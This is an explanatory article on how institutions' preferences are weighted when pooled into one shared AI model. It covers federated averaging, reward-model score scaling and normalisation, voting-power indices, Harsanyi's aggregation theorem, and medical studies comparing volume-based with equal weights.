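# Weighting institutions when their values are pooled into one AI model

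## How several institutions train one model, and where weights come in

Hospitals, firms and countries sometimes train one AI model together. Each brings its own data, and with the data its own view of what a good answer looks like. Where the views differ, one model cannot satisfy all of them, so somebody has to decide how much each institution's view counts. The decision takes the form of a weight: the number by which a procedure multiplies one contributor's input when it combines the inputs of all. A contributor is any institution that supplies data or preferences to the shared model, and weights usually appear as shares that sum to 1. (A weight differs from influence, which is how much the outcome moves when a contributor changes its input.)

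The problem is older than machine learning. Social choice theory, the study of how a group turns many preferences into one decision, developed around elections and committees. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many AI systems already make social choices, often without anyone examining the rule that combines the preferences.

### Why institutions share a model

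Institutions use federated learning mostly because they cannot move their data. Privacy statutes, contracts and export controls restrict patient records, trade secrets and classified files, and *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same obstacle at hospitals, manufacturers and US national laboratories. Federated learning sends the model to the data, so several sites can train one model by sharing model updates or scores while keeping their records on site.

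The method works well enough that the weights are worth debating. Kotevska and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model across four US government supercomputers. Each supercomputer had a different kind of chemistry task, to mimic institutions with different specialities. In eight rounds, the shared model's loss on test questions (a measure of error) fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the model beat every model that a site had trained alone.

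The medical evidence is less conclusive. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) covers 122,251 intensive-care stays at three health systems and twelve prediction tasks. Federated training performed nearly as well as training on the pooled data, with most of the gain in the first five to ten rounds. It remains unclear whether a particular hospital can rely on benefiting.

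Cost is another reason for institutions to train one model together. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups such as hospitals in one city with different specialities, which share core values but differ in emphasis. Training a separate model for each institution would often cost too much to justify.

Institutions that share a model can still get different answers from it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, lists among the possible aims a model that follows whichever perspective the user specifies. Such a model could give two hospitals different answers, and nobody would have to weigh one against the other. But developers often collapse differing judgements into a single preferred answer or score, and then the weight given to each institution matters.

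### What "values" means here

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that "value" has two meanings in this literature. Engineers use it for a numerical estimate of future reward, but in discussions of alignment it means a moral or ethical principle. Institutions pool values in the second sense, and these values reach a model in three forms.

The most common kind of training feedback is a preference between answers. An annotator reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one. Facts settle some questions, but clinical dilemmas often set a patient's autonomy against the duty to do good or to avoid harm. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* points out that these dilemmas call for value judgements.

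Institutions can also write their principles down. A hospital might state that its doctors discuss palliative care before they propose another operation. Developers can turn these principles into preferences by giving them to a language model along with two answers and asking it to choose between them. Lambert describes this practice as "LLM-as-a-judge".

Values are least visible in labels, because labels look like facts. Suppose a doctor predicts that an unconscious patient will not recover, the team withdraws treatment, and the patient dies. The record shows a correct prediction, even if the patient could have lived. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* warns that an algorithm trained on many such records reproduces the earlier doctors' judgements. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a partial remedy, giving such outcomes less statistical weight than outcomes that no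 earlier decision influenced. This reduces the effective amount of data.

### A round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed the standard method, federated averaging, with mobile phones in mind. With institutions in place of phones, a round runs like this:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to the contributors. The coordinator is the party that runs the central server and applies the aggregation rule, a position that, according to Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, carries considerable power.
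2. Each contributor trains the model on its own records, often for several passes, and ends up with a slightly different version.
3. Each contributor sends back its changed parameters, the numbers inside the model. The records stay where they are, although Kotevska and colleagues warn that the parameters can still leak sensitive information.
4. The coordinator merges the versions with the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many inputs into one result. Federated averaging takes an average in proportion to each site's number of records.

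Then the merged model goes out again and the next round begins.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of two neural networks produces a usable model, using networks that read handwritten digits. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random numbers, but it was better than either network when they had started from the same random numbers and then trained on different data. This is why every training round starts from a common model.

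The procedure is not specific to values and could be used on other records, such as X-rays. Preferences usually enter a language model through another kind of training, which developers can run on its own or combine with federated training.

### A round of training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how well they fit a contributor's preferences. The usual method, which Lambert sets out in full, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

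P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In each round of training that follows, the language model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty normally keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting version. The people who made the comparisons play no further part, and the language model receives one number per answer even where they disagreed.

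### Three places where weights enter

Weights can enter through the mix of training data, through the averaging of model updates, or through the combining of reward scores.

Weights come in first through the data mix, which developers can change without altering the training algorithm. Suppose two hospitals compare the same pair of answers, X and Y. One supplies 900 comparisons and always picks X, while the other supplies 300 and always picks Y. If the developers pool everything, three quarters of the records favour X. The best-fitting reward model then scores X about 1.1 above Y (the gap at which the formula gives 75%), and training pushes the language model towards X. If they draw equally from the two hospitals, the gap is zero.

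*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard reward-model training on the preferences of people who disagree follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the others. This average is taken over the training data, so a contributor with more records has a larger share of the votes.

Details of data collection can also change how much each institution counts. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36. Without a correction, a case from a hospital that ranks nine answers would count six times as much as a case from a hospital that ranks four. Lambert describes OpenAI's correction, which averages the pairs from each prompt so that every prompt counts once. Such choices do not always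 change the results much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculates one of its statistics twice, first counting every pair equally and then counting every annotator equally so that prolific annotators cannot dominate. The two versions differ by less than one point in every category.

When contributors keep their records at home, the weights are applied when their model updates are averaged. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) divided international survey data into groups and had each group train a copy of a shared preference predictor, which can serve as a reward model. The server averaged the copies in proportion to the size of each group's preference dataset. On groups left out of training, the predictor's alignment score was about 4% better than that of a centrally trained one. The researchers compared federated training with central training and did not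 test other weights.

Contributors can also score answers separately and have their scores merged later. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) tested this in a follow-up experiment, reported in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, which treated each country in the survey data as one contributor. The server sent out the language model's answers, each country's reward model scored them, and only the scores came back. The server then had to combine the countries' scores for each answer into a single score.

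The choice of weights can change which answer training favours. Suppose one hospital scores answer X at 0.9 and answer Y at 0.5, while another scores X at 0.3 and Y at 0.8. With equal weights, X gets 0.60 and Y gets 0.65, so training favours Y. If the first hospital's weight is 0.75 and the second's is 0.25, X gets 0.75 and Y about 0.58, so training favours X. Sun and colleagues study a rule of this kind, in which each group reports its size and a reward model, and training maximises the size-weighted sum of the groups' expected scores, minus a penalty for drift. A server could also combine scores in other ways, such as taking the lowest score each answer receives. Srewa and colleagues argue that the choice of method is more than a technical detail, because it determines whose preferences the model prioritises.

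One project can contain several of these steps. The follow-up experiment took its reward models from the PluralLLM method, which weights updates by dataset size when averaging them, and then applied a separate rule to the scores. A consortium using this approach could agree to weight the scores equally and still use reward models whose training gave the most weight to the largest dataset.

### Unstated weights are still weights

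A consortium that never discusses weights still uses them, because the software has defaults. Flower's *FedAvg*, the averaging routine in an open-source federated learning framework, weights each site by its number of examples by default. The Vector Institute's *Source code for fl4health.strategies.basic_fedavg*, from a Canadian library for health research, has a single switch between weighting by dataset size and a uniform average, with dataset size as the default.

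NVIDIA's framework, FLARE, is easier to misread. According to the documentation in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.workflows.fedavg* (2023), sites are weighted equally if the user leaves the setting blank. But the code gives each site a weight of 1 and then multiplies it by the number of training steps the site reports for the round, and a site with more records normally runs more steps. Entering 1 for every hospital would therefore change nothing. To get equal weights, the coordinator would have to cancel out the difference in steps, have every site run the same number, or supply its own aggregation rule. A companion file, NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_opt.pt.recipes.fedavg*, more accurately describes the average as depending on the amount of local training data.

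Uniform weights are not neutral either, since giving each institution one vote is itself a contested choice. An and Du make the broader point that the objective in feedback training implements a particular voting rule even when its designers mean to stay agnostic.

### Four hospitals that disagree

End-of-life care is a good test case because real hospitals differ so much. *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units* cites published groups of patients in which withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment preceded from 0% to 84% of deaths. It also cites a study of 141 US units in which the risk-adjusted share of patients who arrived with treatment limits already in place ranged from under 1% to 20.9%. Measurable features of the hospitals could not explain the spread.

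Four hypothetical hospitals share a model that advises clinicians on end-of-life treatment. Each wants the model at a particular point on a scale from 0 (comfort first) to 10 (prolonging life first).

| Hospital | Preferred setting (0–10) | Preference records | People served | Score on checkable prognosis questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, research hospital | 8 | 60,000 | 400,000 | 80% |
| B, city hospital | 4 | 25,000 | 900,000 | 60% |
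| C, rural network | 2 | 10,000 | 1,600,000 | 70% |
| D, specialist centre | 6 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 90% |

A preference record is one comparison between two answers. The last column gives the share of prognosis questions each hospital gets right, counting only questions whose answers can later be checked, such as whether a patient was alive after 90 days. No real hospital's ethics fits on a single scale, but using one number per hospital makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

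Four schemes would turn these columns into weights. Weighting by volume of data gives each hospital a weight equal to its share of the 100,000 preference records. One vote per institution gives each hospital a quarter of the weight. Weighting by the number of people affected gives each hospital a weight equal to its share of the 3 million people served. Weighting by expertise gives more weight to hospitals that score higher on the prognosis questions. Other rules shift weight during training towards whichever hospital the model currently serves worst.

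## What a weight does, and why it differs from influence

Each of the four schemes produces a list of weights. To produce a model, somebody also has to choose an aggregation rule, and the same weights can lead to very different results under different rules.

### One set of weights, two results

Suppose the hospitals set their weights by volume of data, so that A has 0.60, B 0.25, C 0.10 and D 0.05. They multiply each hospital's dissatisfaction by its weight and want the setting with the lowest total. Which setting that is depends on how they measure dissatisfaction.

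They could square the distance between the model's setting x and each hospital's preferred setting pᵢ, and minimise

Σ wᵢ (x − pᵢ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = Σ wᵢpᵢ, the weighted average. Here that is 0.60 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 6.3.

Or they could use the plain distance, and minimise

Σ wᵢ |x − pᵢ|

Raising the setting a little now brings it closer to every hospital above it and takes it further from every hospital below it, by the same amount. The total therefore falls as long as more weight lies above the setting than below, and stops falling at the weighted median. B, C and D have only 0.40 between them, so the total keeps falling until the setting reaches 8, A's preference.

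Under the average, a hospital's influence equals its weight. If it moves its preferred setting by one point, the result moves by 0.60 of a point for A and 0.05 for D. Under the median, A alone determines the result, and B's weight of 0.25 has no effect. If B asked for 0 instead of 4, the average would fall from 6.3 to 5.3, but the median would stay at 8.

The median still has the advantage that one contributor with an extreme position cannot drag the result far, provided no contributor holds more than half the weight. Both the mean and the median also extend from a single scale to a model with many parameters. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, define the arithmetic mean of several decision rules as the rule that minimises weighted squared distance to them, and the geometric median as the rule that minimises weighted distance.

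### Votes and voting power

Some of a consortium's decisions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release a new version of the model. Institutions usually answer these with a bloc vote, in which each casts its whole weight one way, whatever its members' disagreements. The usual measure of influence here is the Banzhaf index. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. As Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, sets it out, the index is the member's share of all such critical positions:

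βᵢ = ηᵢ / Σ ηⱼ

where ηᵢ is the number of winning coalitions to which member i is critical.

Suppose the hospitals allocate votes by their rank in population served, with 4 for C, 3 for B, 2 for A and 1 for D, and a proposal needs 6 of the 10 votes. Seven coalitions can pass it.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---:|---|
| B, C | 7 | B, C |
| A, C | 6 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 9 | C |
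| B, C, D | 8 | B, C |
| A, C, D | 7 | A, C |
| A, B, D | 6 | A, B, D |
| A, B, C, D | 10 | none |

Of the twelve critical positions, C has five, B and A have three each, and D has one, so the indices are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has 50% more votes than A but no more influence, because whenever adding B's three votes to those of C, D or both produces a win, adding A's two does as well.

Raising the threshold changes the institutions' influence even if their votes stay the same. If a proposal needs 7 votes, the indices become 5/10 for C, 3/10 for B, and 1/10 each for A and D. A loses more than half its influence and now has no more than D, which has half as many votes.

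A member can gain power while its share of the votes falls. Dreyer and Schotter (1980), in *Power Relationships in the International Monetary Fund*, studied an amendment to the IMF's rules that took effect in April 1978. Under the new distribution of votes, 38 countries had a smaller share than before but a higher Banzhaf index. The IMF also raised its required majority from 80% to 85%, which may explain part of the change.

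The effect can also occur when the threshold stays the same. In *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution"*, Fischer and Schotter give an example with three members in which a proposal always needs more than 70% of the votes. With shares of 55%, 35% and 10%, the first two members have half the power each and the third has none. If the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, the first member's share falls but its power rises from 1/2 to 3/5, because it can now pass a proposal with either of the other members, when before it needed the second.

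Fischer and Schotter also prove that under simple majority rule, any body with four or more members has some redistribution of weights that produces this paradox. In simulations with six members, it occurred in about 30% of cases. That figure overstates the risk in an ordinary reform, because they drew the old and new weights independently at random, and real reforms usually change the weights less.

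One weakness of the Banzhaf index is that it treats every coalition as equally likely. B and C both want a model that leans towards comfort, so they would probably vote together often, and their 7 votes can pass anything. A's real influence may then be well below 3/12. Other indices can also give very different results. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each member tips a coalition into a majority when members join in random order. For the four hospitals, with a threshold of 6, it gives the same figures as Banzhaf. But Petróczy calculates both for a body in which one member has 20% of the weight and 200 small members share the rest. The large member has 98% of the power on the Banzhaf index and 25% on the Shapley–Shubik index.

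A measure of power can hide a veto when decisions need a large majority. Petróczy finds that the United States, with 16.49% of the IMF's votes, has 23.26% of the power when decisions need half the votes and 2.90% when they need 85%. Japan, with 6.14% of the votes, also has 2.90% at the higher threshold, even though the United States can block such a decision alone and Japan cannot. Anyone who mainly worries about vetoes would do better to check directly who can block a decision.

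If a consortium wants influence to match weight, it can change either the threshold or the votes. Petróczy estimates that a threshold of 58% or 59% would bring influence closest to weight at the IMF. Fewer proposals could then pass, because at 58% only about 26% of all possible coalitions would be large enough. Leech, in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, recommends changing the votes until each member has the intended share of power. Neither method necessarily works for choices among three or more options. Petróczy cites work by Kurz and colleagues on the election of the IMF's managing director, in which switching the voting rule often shifted influence more than changing the weights did.

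### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

Because so much depends on the rule, a principled reason for choosing one would help. The best-known argument for a weighted sum is the aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify considering only weighted sums.

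Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three premises:

- Each individual's ranking of risky prospects follows expected utility theory, so that the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- The overall ranking, the one that says what is better all things considered, follows the same theory.
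- If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof using two people and some fruit, which works equally well for two hospitals. Let each hospital's utility run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. A proposed policy gives hospital B utility b and hospital C utility c. On the overall scale, 0 means that both get their worst outcome and 1 means that both get their best.

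1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, either both hospitals get what the policy offers them or both get their worst outcome. In the other, exactly one hospital gets what the policy offers it and the other gets its worst outcome. Each hospital faces the same odds either way, so by the Pareto principle the two tosses are equally good.
2. Let w_B be the overall value of B getting its best outcome while C gets its worst. For B, the policy is worth the same as a chance b of its best outcome. So if B alone gets what the policy offers, the overall value is b × w_B. By the same reasoning, the value for C alone is c × w_C.
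3. One toss is worth half the policy's overall value and the other is worth half of b × w_B + c × w_C. The policy's overall value is therefore w_B × b + w_C × c.

The proof does not determine w_B or w_C. These weights represent how good it is overall for one hospital to do well while the other does badly, which is what the consortium is arguing about. Greaves accepts that the theorem establishes at most a weighted sum.

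Deriving equal weights requires another premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use impartiality, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The premise is attractive for people but harder to accept for hospitals. C serves 1.6 million people and D serves 100,000, so C could reasonably deny that swapping their fortunes would produce an equally good outcome.

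The premises are open to dispute. Someone who values equality can reject the first step of the proof, because one coin toss always leaves the hospitals equally well or badly treated relative to the policy, while the other always favours one of them. Greaves also reports an objection from Mongin and d'Aspremont that people may be the final authority on their own tastes, but their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. In medicine, two hospitals might back a policy only because they hold contradictory views about prognosis, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the policy is good.

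Applying the theorem to a shared model raises two more problems. Harsanyi meant the Pareto principle to make overall value depend on individual people, but a hospital is an organisation whose members disagree. The proof also assumes that any outcome for one party can be combined with any outcome for the other, but hospitals that share a model all get the same one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that a version of the theorem holds without this assumption, though the weights may not be unique. The theorem therefore gives a consortium some reason to add up utilities, but very little help with setting the weights.

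### The weight hidden in the reward scale

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, one can build the weights into the scales and write the result as a plain sum. Conversely, a sum with equal weights can in effect weight institutions unequally if their scales differ.

Suppose each hospital's reward model scores a setting x at −(x − pᵢ)², and the coordinator gives all four scores a weight of 0.25. The best setting is the plain average, 5.0. Now suppose A's reward model produces scores twice as far apart, −2(x − 8)². A still ranks every setting exactly as before. But the best setting becomes

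(2 × 8 + 4 + 2 + 6) / 5 = 5.6

If hospital i has an agreed weight wᵢ and a scale of width sᵢ, its effective weight is wᵢsᵢ / Σ wⱼsⱼ. Hospital A's effective weight has risen from 0.25 to 0.40, and the other hospitals' have fallen to 0.20 each, although the agreement still gives every hospital a weight of 0.25.

A hospital could widen the gaps between its scores on purpose, but this can easily happen by accident. In the standard reward-model formula, a wider gap between two scores corresponds to a more consistent choice. If A's doctors follow a strict protocol and choose more consistently than doctors elsewhere, A's reward model will learn wider gaps. A then gains influence because its staff agree with one another, which may or may not be a good reason.

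The evidence that scale matters in real training comes mostly from developers who combine rewards for different goals, such as correctness and safety. The same arithmetic applies when the rewards come from different institutions. Many of these developers use GRPO, a training algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives a worked example in which one of three rewards has a much larger scale than the others and accounts for about 91% of the total variance. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem in a medical model that combines yes-or-no checks with continuous scores. If developers simply add the rewards, those with larger numerical ranges dominate, and small but critical signals get lost.

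### What normalisation assumes

The usual remedy is to put every contributor's scores on a common scale before adding them:

zᵢ = (rᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ is the average of the contributor's scores and σᵢ is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Standard GRPO also rescales rewards, but only after adding them up, so the reward with the widest scale dominates the total. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales each reward separately before adding them. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the combined training signal, which is 1/√K for K rewards, or 0.5 for each of four hospitals. *DVAO* (2026) describes a similar method, GDPO, as a common alternative to the usual weighted sum of raw rewards.

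Normalisation would cancel the doubling of A's scores, but it would not give the four hospitals equal weight. Suppose the model's answers are spread evenly over the scale from 0 to 10. If a hospital's preference is near one end, some answers are very far from it, so the hospital's squared distances vary more. Their standard deviation is about 18.9 for A and C and 9.4 for B and D. Dividing each hospital's scores by its standard deviation gives B and D an effective weight of 1/3 each and A and C 1/6 each. The best setting is still 5.0, but only because the four preferences are symmetric around the middle of the scale.

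Developers who normalise assume that every hospital has the same amount at stake, which may be false. One hospital might barely care which of two answers the model gives, while another sees one as good care and the other as cruelty, and normalisation would give both preferences equal force. If developers rescale within each group of answers to a prompt, every hospital's scores have the same spread on every question, including those it hardly cares about. *Quark Medical Alignment* instead estimates one mean and standard deviation per reward at the start and keeps them fixed, because the statistics fluctuate sharply early in training. A hospital's scores could then still show that it cares more about some questions than others, but its overall strength of preference would remain standardised.

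Adding unadjusted scores still treats one point from A as worth one point from B. Any sum of scores therefore involves comparing strength of preference across contributors. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng says that many modern economists reject such comparisons between people. Ng defends them and proposes the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive as a common unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out the awkward consequence that, with units like this, a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement. Hospitals have no feelings to measure, so a consortium would need to agree on some other unit, such as how many patients an answer affects and how badly a wrong one would harm them.

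### Averaging rules that a model will use many times

A trained model applies the same rule to thousands of cases, so a hospital that loses one case may lose all similar ones, whereas a committee can make up for one vote in the next. Baharav and colleagues study this problem for rules that score items on several features and rank them by total score. Each group has its own numbers for how much each feature should count, and the usual way to combine the groups is to average those numbers.

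A weighted average of values can be much less of a compromise than the weights suggest. Suppose a model ranks answers by how strongly they favour prolonging life. Hospitals with 0.60 of the weight want high scores first, and hospitals with 0.40 want the opposite. Averaging multiplies every score by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, which does not change their order. The model therefore ranks every pair of answers as the majority would, even though the minority has 40% of the weight.

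Baharav and colleagues propose a standard called individual proportionality, under which a group with a share α of the population should agree with the model on at least a share α of pairwise comparisons, on average over time. They prove that the angular mean meets this standard. This rule represents each group's priorities as a direction and minimises the weighted squared angles to the groups, whereas the ordinary mean minimises squared distances. In the 60–40 case, with at least two features, the angular mean points 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 degrees from the minority's. Agreement falls linearly as the angle grows, so the majority agrees with the model on 60% of comparisons and the minority on 40%. The proof assumes that items vary equally in all directions, but the rule still worked in tests where they did not.

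The choice of rule often made little difference when Baharav and colleagues used people's real judgements about self-driving-car dilemmas, kidney allocation and food donation. The participants' priorities were similar enough that the ordinary and angular means were within about one degree of each other. In the kidney data, even the participant who agreed least with the ordinary mean agreed with it on about a third of the comparisons.

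The researchers then kept only the two features that produced the most varied disagreement. The worst-served participant in the kidney data got 0.3 times the proportional share under the ordinary mean and 3.3 times under the angular mean. With 404 participants, a proportional share is agreement on 1/404 of the comparisons, so even 3.3 times that share is less than 1%. This standard guarantees small contributors very little. It would guarantee Hospital D, with a weight of 0.05, agreement on 5% of comparisons, while a random ranking would agree with it on about half.

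### Tracing training choices to each party's welfare

Proportionality counts how often a contributor gets its way, and leaves out how much each case matters to it. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a method that includes both. For each question the model will face, they take the difference between two possible answers on a set of features. They multiply it by the probability that the model picks the first answer, minus one half. Averaging over all questions gives what they call the model's impact, ψ. If θₙ lists how much party n values each feature, that party's welfare is

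Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

Zero means the party does as well as it would if the model chose at random. Suppose one answer scores a point higher on prolonging life and the model picks it 80% of the time. The impact is 0.3, so a hospital that values the point at +1 gains 0.3, and one that values it at −1 loses 0.3.

In ordinary feedback training, an institution's weight is its share of the labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooling everyone's comparisons has the same expected effect on welfare as a lottery that, for each question, picks at random one of the people who labelled it and follows that person's choice. A hospital that supplied a quarter of the labels on every kind of question would get its doctors' choice a quarter of the time. The result assumes that the training questions resemble those the model will face, and that the model answers with the probabilities it has learned. If developers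 push the model towards always giving the higher-scoring answer, a hospital with a quarter of the labels could lose every time to one with three quarters. Its influence would then depend on how developers set the model to choose answers, as well as on its weight.

Guarantees also act as weights. A consortium might maximise total welfare on condition that no hospital falls below some minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum in which each hospital has weight wₙ + ηₙ, where wₙ is its stated weight and ηₙ is positive only if its minimum constrains the result. If C's stated weight is 0.10 and its minimum is binding, the consortium gets a model that a higher weight for C would have produced without the guarantee.

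Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people over chatbot answers. Maximising total welfare and ordinary feedback training both left some people worse off than a model that chose at random would have. Setting a minimum removed the harm below that level but reduced average welfare, and the reduction grew as the minimum rose. Most of the reduction came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted sharply with everyone else's. These calculations treat preferences as a weighted sum of known features. A hospital's views on end-of-life care may not fit that form, and the researchers leave measuring such errors to future work.

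## Weighting by volume of data

Weighting by volume gives each institution a weight equal to its share of the records. Most federated learning software does this by default. Researchers who propose other weights usually test them against this scheme, so more evidence exists for it than for the others.

### Every record counts once

McMahan and colleagues write the aim of federated training as finding the model m that minimises

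f(m) = Σ (nₖ / n) Fₖ(m)

Here nₖ is the number of records at site k, n is the total across all sites, and Fₖ(m) is the model's average error on site k's records. Each record's error has a weight of 1/nₖ in its own site's average. Multiplying by nₖ/n gives every record the same weight, 1/n. The weighted sum is therefore the average error over all the records, which a developer would minimise if all the data were in one place.

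The coordinator uses the same shares to average the sites' parameters. If each site takes one training step on all its records before the coordinator averages, the result is exactly one step on the pooled data. Sites usually take many steps between averages to reduce communication, which makes the match approximate, though it can still be close. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* estimated angles of the lower spine from images held by several hospitals. At two hospitals with few images, the average errors for one angle were 5.42° and 6.93° with federated averaging, compared with 5.15° and 7.04° with central training. Models that these hospitals trained alone had errors of 11.14° and 16.49°.

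For the four hypothetical hospitals, a weighted average using volume weights gives a setting of 6.3. Pooling all 100,000 preference records and averaging them would give the same number. Nobody has to argue for 6.3, since it follows from how many comparisons each hospital happened to record.

Federated averaging appeared at a conference in 2017, and no single method has replaced it. *Federated Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) uses it to train a model for heart disease risk because it had been competitive with more complex algorithms in earlier tests. Others have moved away from weighting sites by their number of records. In *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining* (2026), every site runs the same number of training steps, and sites get more weight if they have more reliable information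 about how brains vary with age, or if the model still reconstructs their scans poorly.

### The statistical argument

The usual defence of volume weights is that more records mean less noise. It needs three premises:

1. All sites are measuring the same quantity.
2. Each record is equally noisy, and the errors in different records are independent.
3. The aim is the combined estimate with the smallest expected error.

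If a single record has variance s², site i's average has variance s²/nᵢ, and the weighted average of all sites has variance Σ wᵢ² s²/nᵢ. This is smallest when wᵢ = nᵢ/n. If the premises hold, volume weights give the four hospitals' pooled average the precision of 100,000 records, compared with about 45,000 under equal weights.

The first premise often fails. A hospital's scanner, patients or coding habits can push all its records in one direction, and collecting more of them does not reduce that bias. Biases cancel only across sites. If they are independent and have variance τ², the average retains a bias with variance τ² Σ wᵢ², which is smallest with equal weights. For the four hospitals it is 0.25τ² with equal weights and 0.435τ² with volume weights. Taking both problems into account, the best weights are proportional to

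1 / (τ² + s²/nᵢ)

The weights are close to volume weights when sites have few records, because noise dominates, and nearly equal when every site has many, because bias dominates. *Asking the Crowd the Right Question* (2026) compares nine weighting rules on sites with biases of this kind. In one experiment, training settled at an error of about 0.0336 with equal weights and at a higher error with volume weights.

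### What medical studies found

Hospital data have both noise and bias, so researchers have to measure which weights work better. Four studies compare volume weights with equal weights. Veeranki, Hayn and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, predicted delirium in 29,479 patients from eleven Austrian hospital networks. Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of localization*, trained models on 43,926 cases from 23 US hospitals to predict kidney injury after heart surgery. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used three public datasets that keep their original divisions by institution or region. Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues (2026), in *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*, merged models trained on collections from the United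 States, Vietnam and Spain.

| Task | Study | Sites | Measure | Equal weights | Volume weights |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Delirium | Veeranki and colleagues | 11 | AUC | 0.794 | 0.830 |
| Kidney injury, any stage | Cao and colleagues | 23 | AUC | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Kidney injury, most severe stage | Cao and colleagues | 23 | AUC | 0.838 | 0.884 |
| Heart disease | Malkani | 4 | Accuracy | 70.9% | 74.3% |
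| Breast cancer survival | Malkani | 6 | C-index | 0.820 | 0.826 |
| Skin lesions | Malkani | 6 | Balanced accuracy | 49.6% | 54.8% |
| Chest X-ray findings | Poudel and colleagues | 4 | AUC | 0.781 | 0.743 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The C-index applies the same idea to the order in which patients die. Balanced accuracy gives rare and common diagnoses equal importance.

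Volume weights did better in every row except the last. The scoring method may explain part of this. Cao and colleagues report results for all test patients together, and Malkani weights the heart disease average by patients, so a large hospital counts for more in the test as well as in training. The worst-served hospital can do worse while the average improves. In the heart disease data, its accuracy fell from 66.6% with equal weights to 63.0% with volume weights, but in the skin data the worst-served centre gained five points.

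In the chest X-ray study, every collection counts equally in the score. The largest collection supplied about half the training images but was the least useful. The model trained on it alone had an average AUC of 0.618, compared with 0.740 for a model trained on a collection of 12,000 images, less than a tenth of the size. Poudel and colleagues merged the models only once in this comparison and ran it with a single random seed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They used equal weights in their main experiments.

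*Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) reports accuracy of 58.9% with volume weights and 68.5% with equal weights. The largest dataset dominated training under both. Equal weights also did better outside medicine, by 1.37 percentage points, in a test on pet images in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026).

A large site can still help small ones. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* compares groups of sites that hold the same total amount of data. Groups with one large site and several small ones trained better models than groups of equal-sized sites, especially when data were scarce. The researchers suspect that the large site trains a good model early and the small sites then build on it. This is a reason to include a large hospital in the consortium, but it doesn't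 show how much weight the hospital should have.

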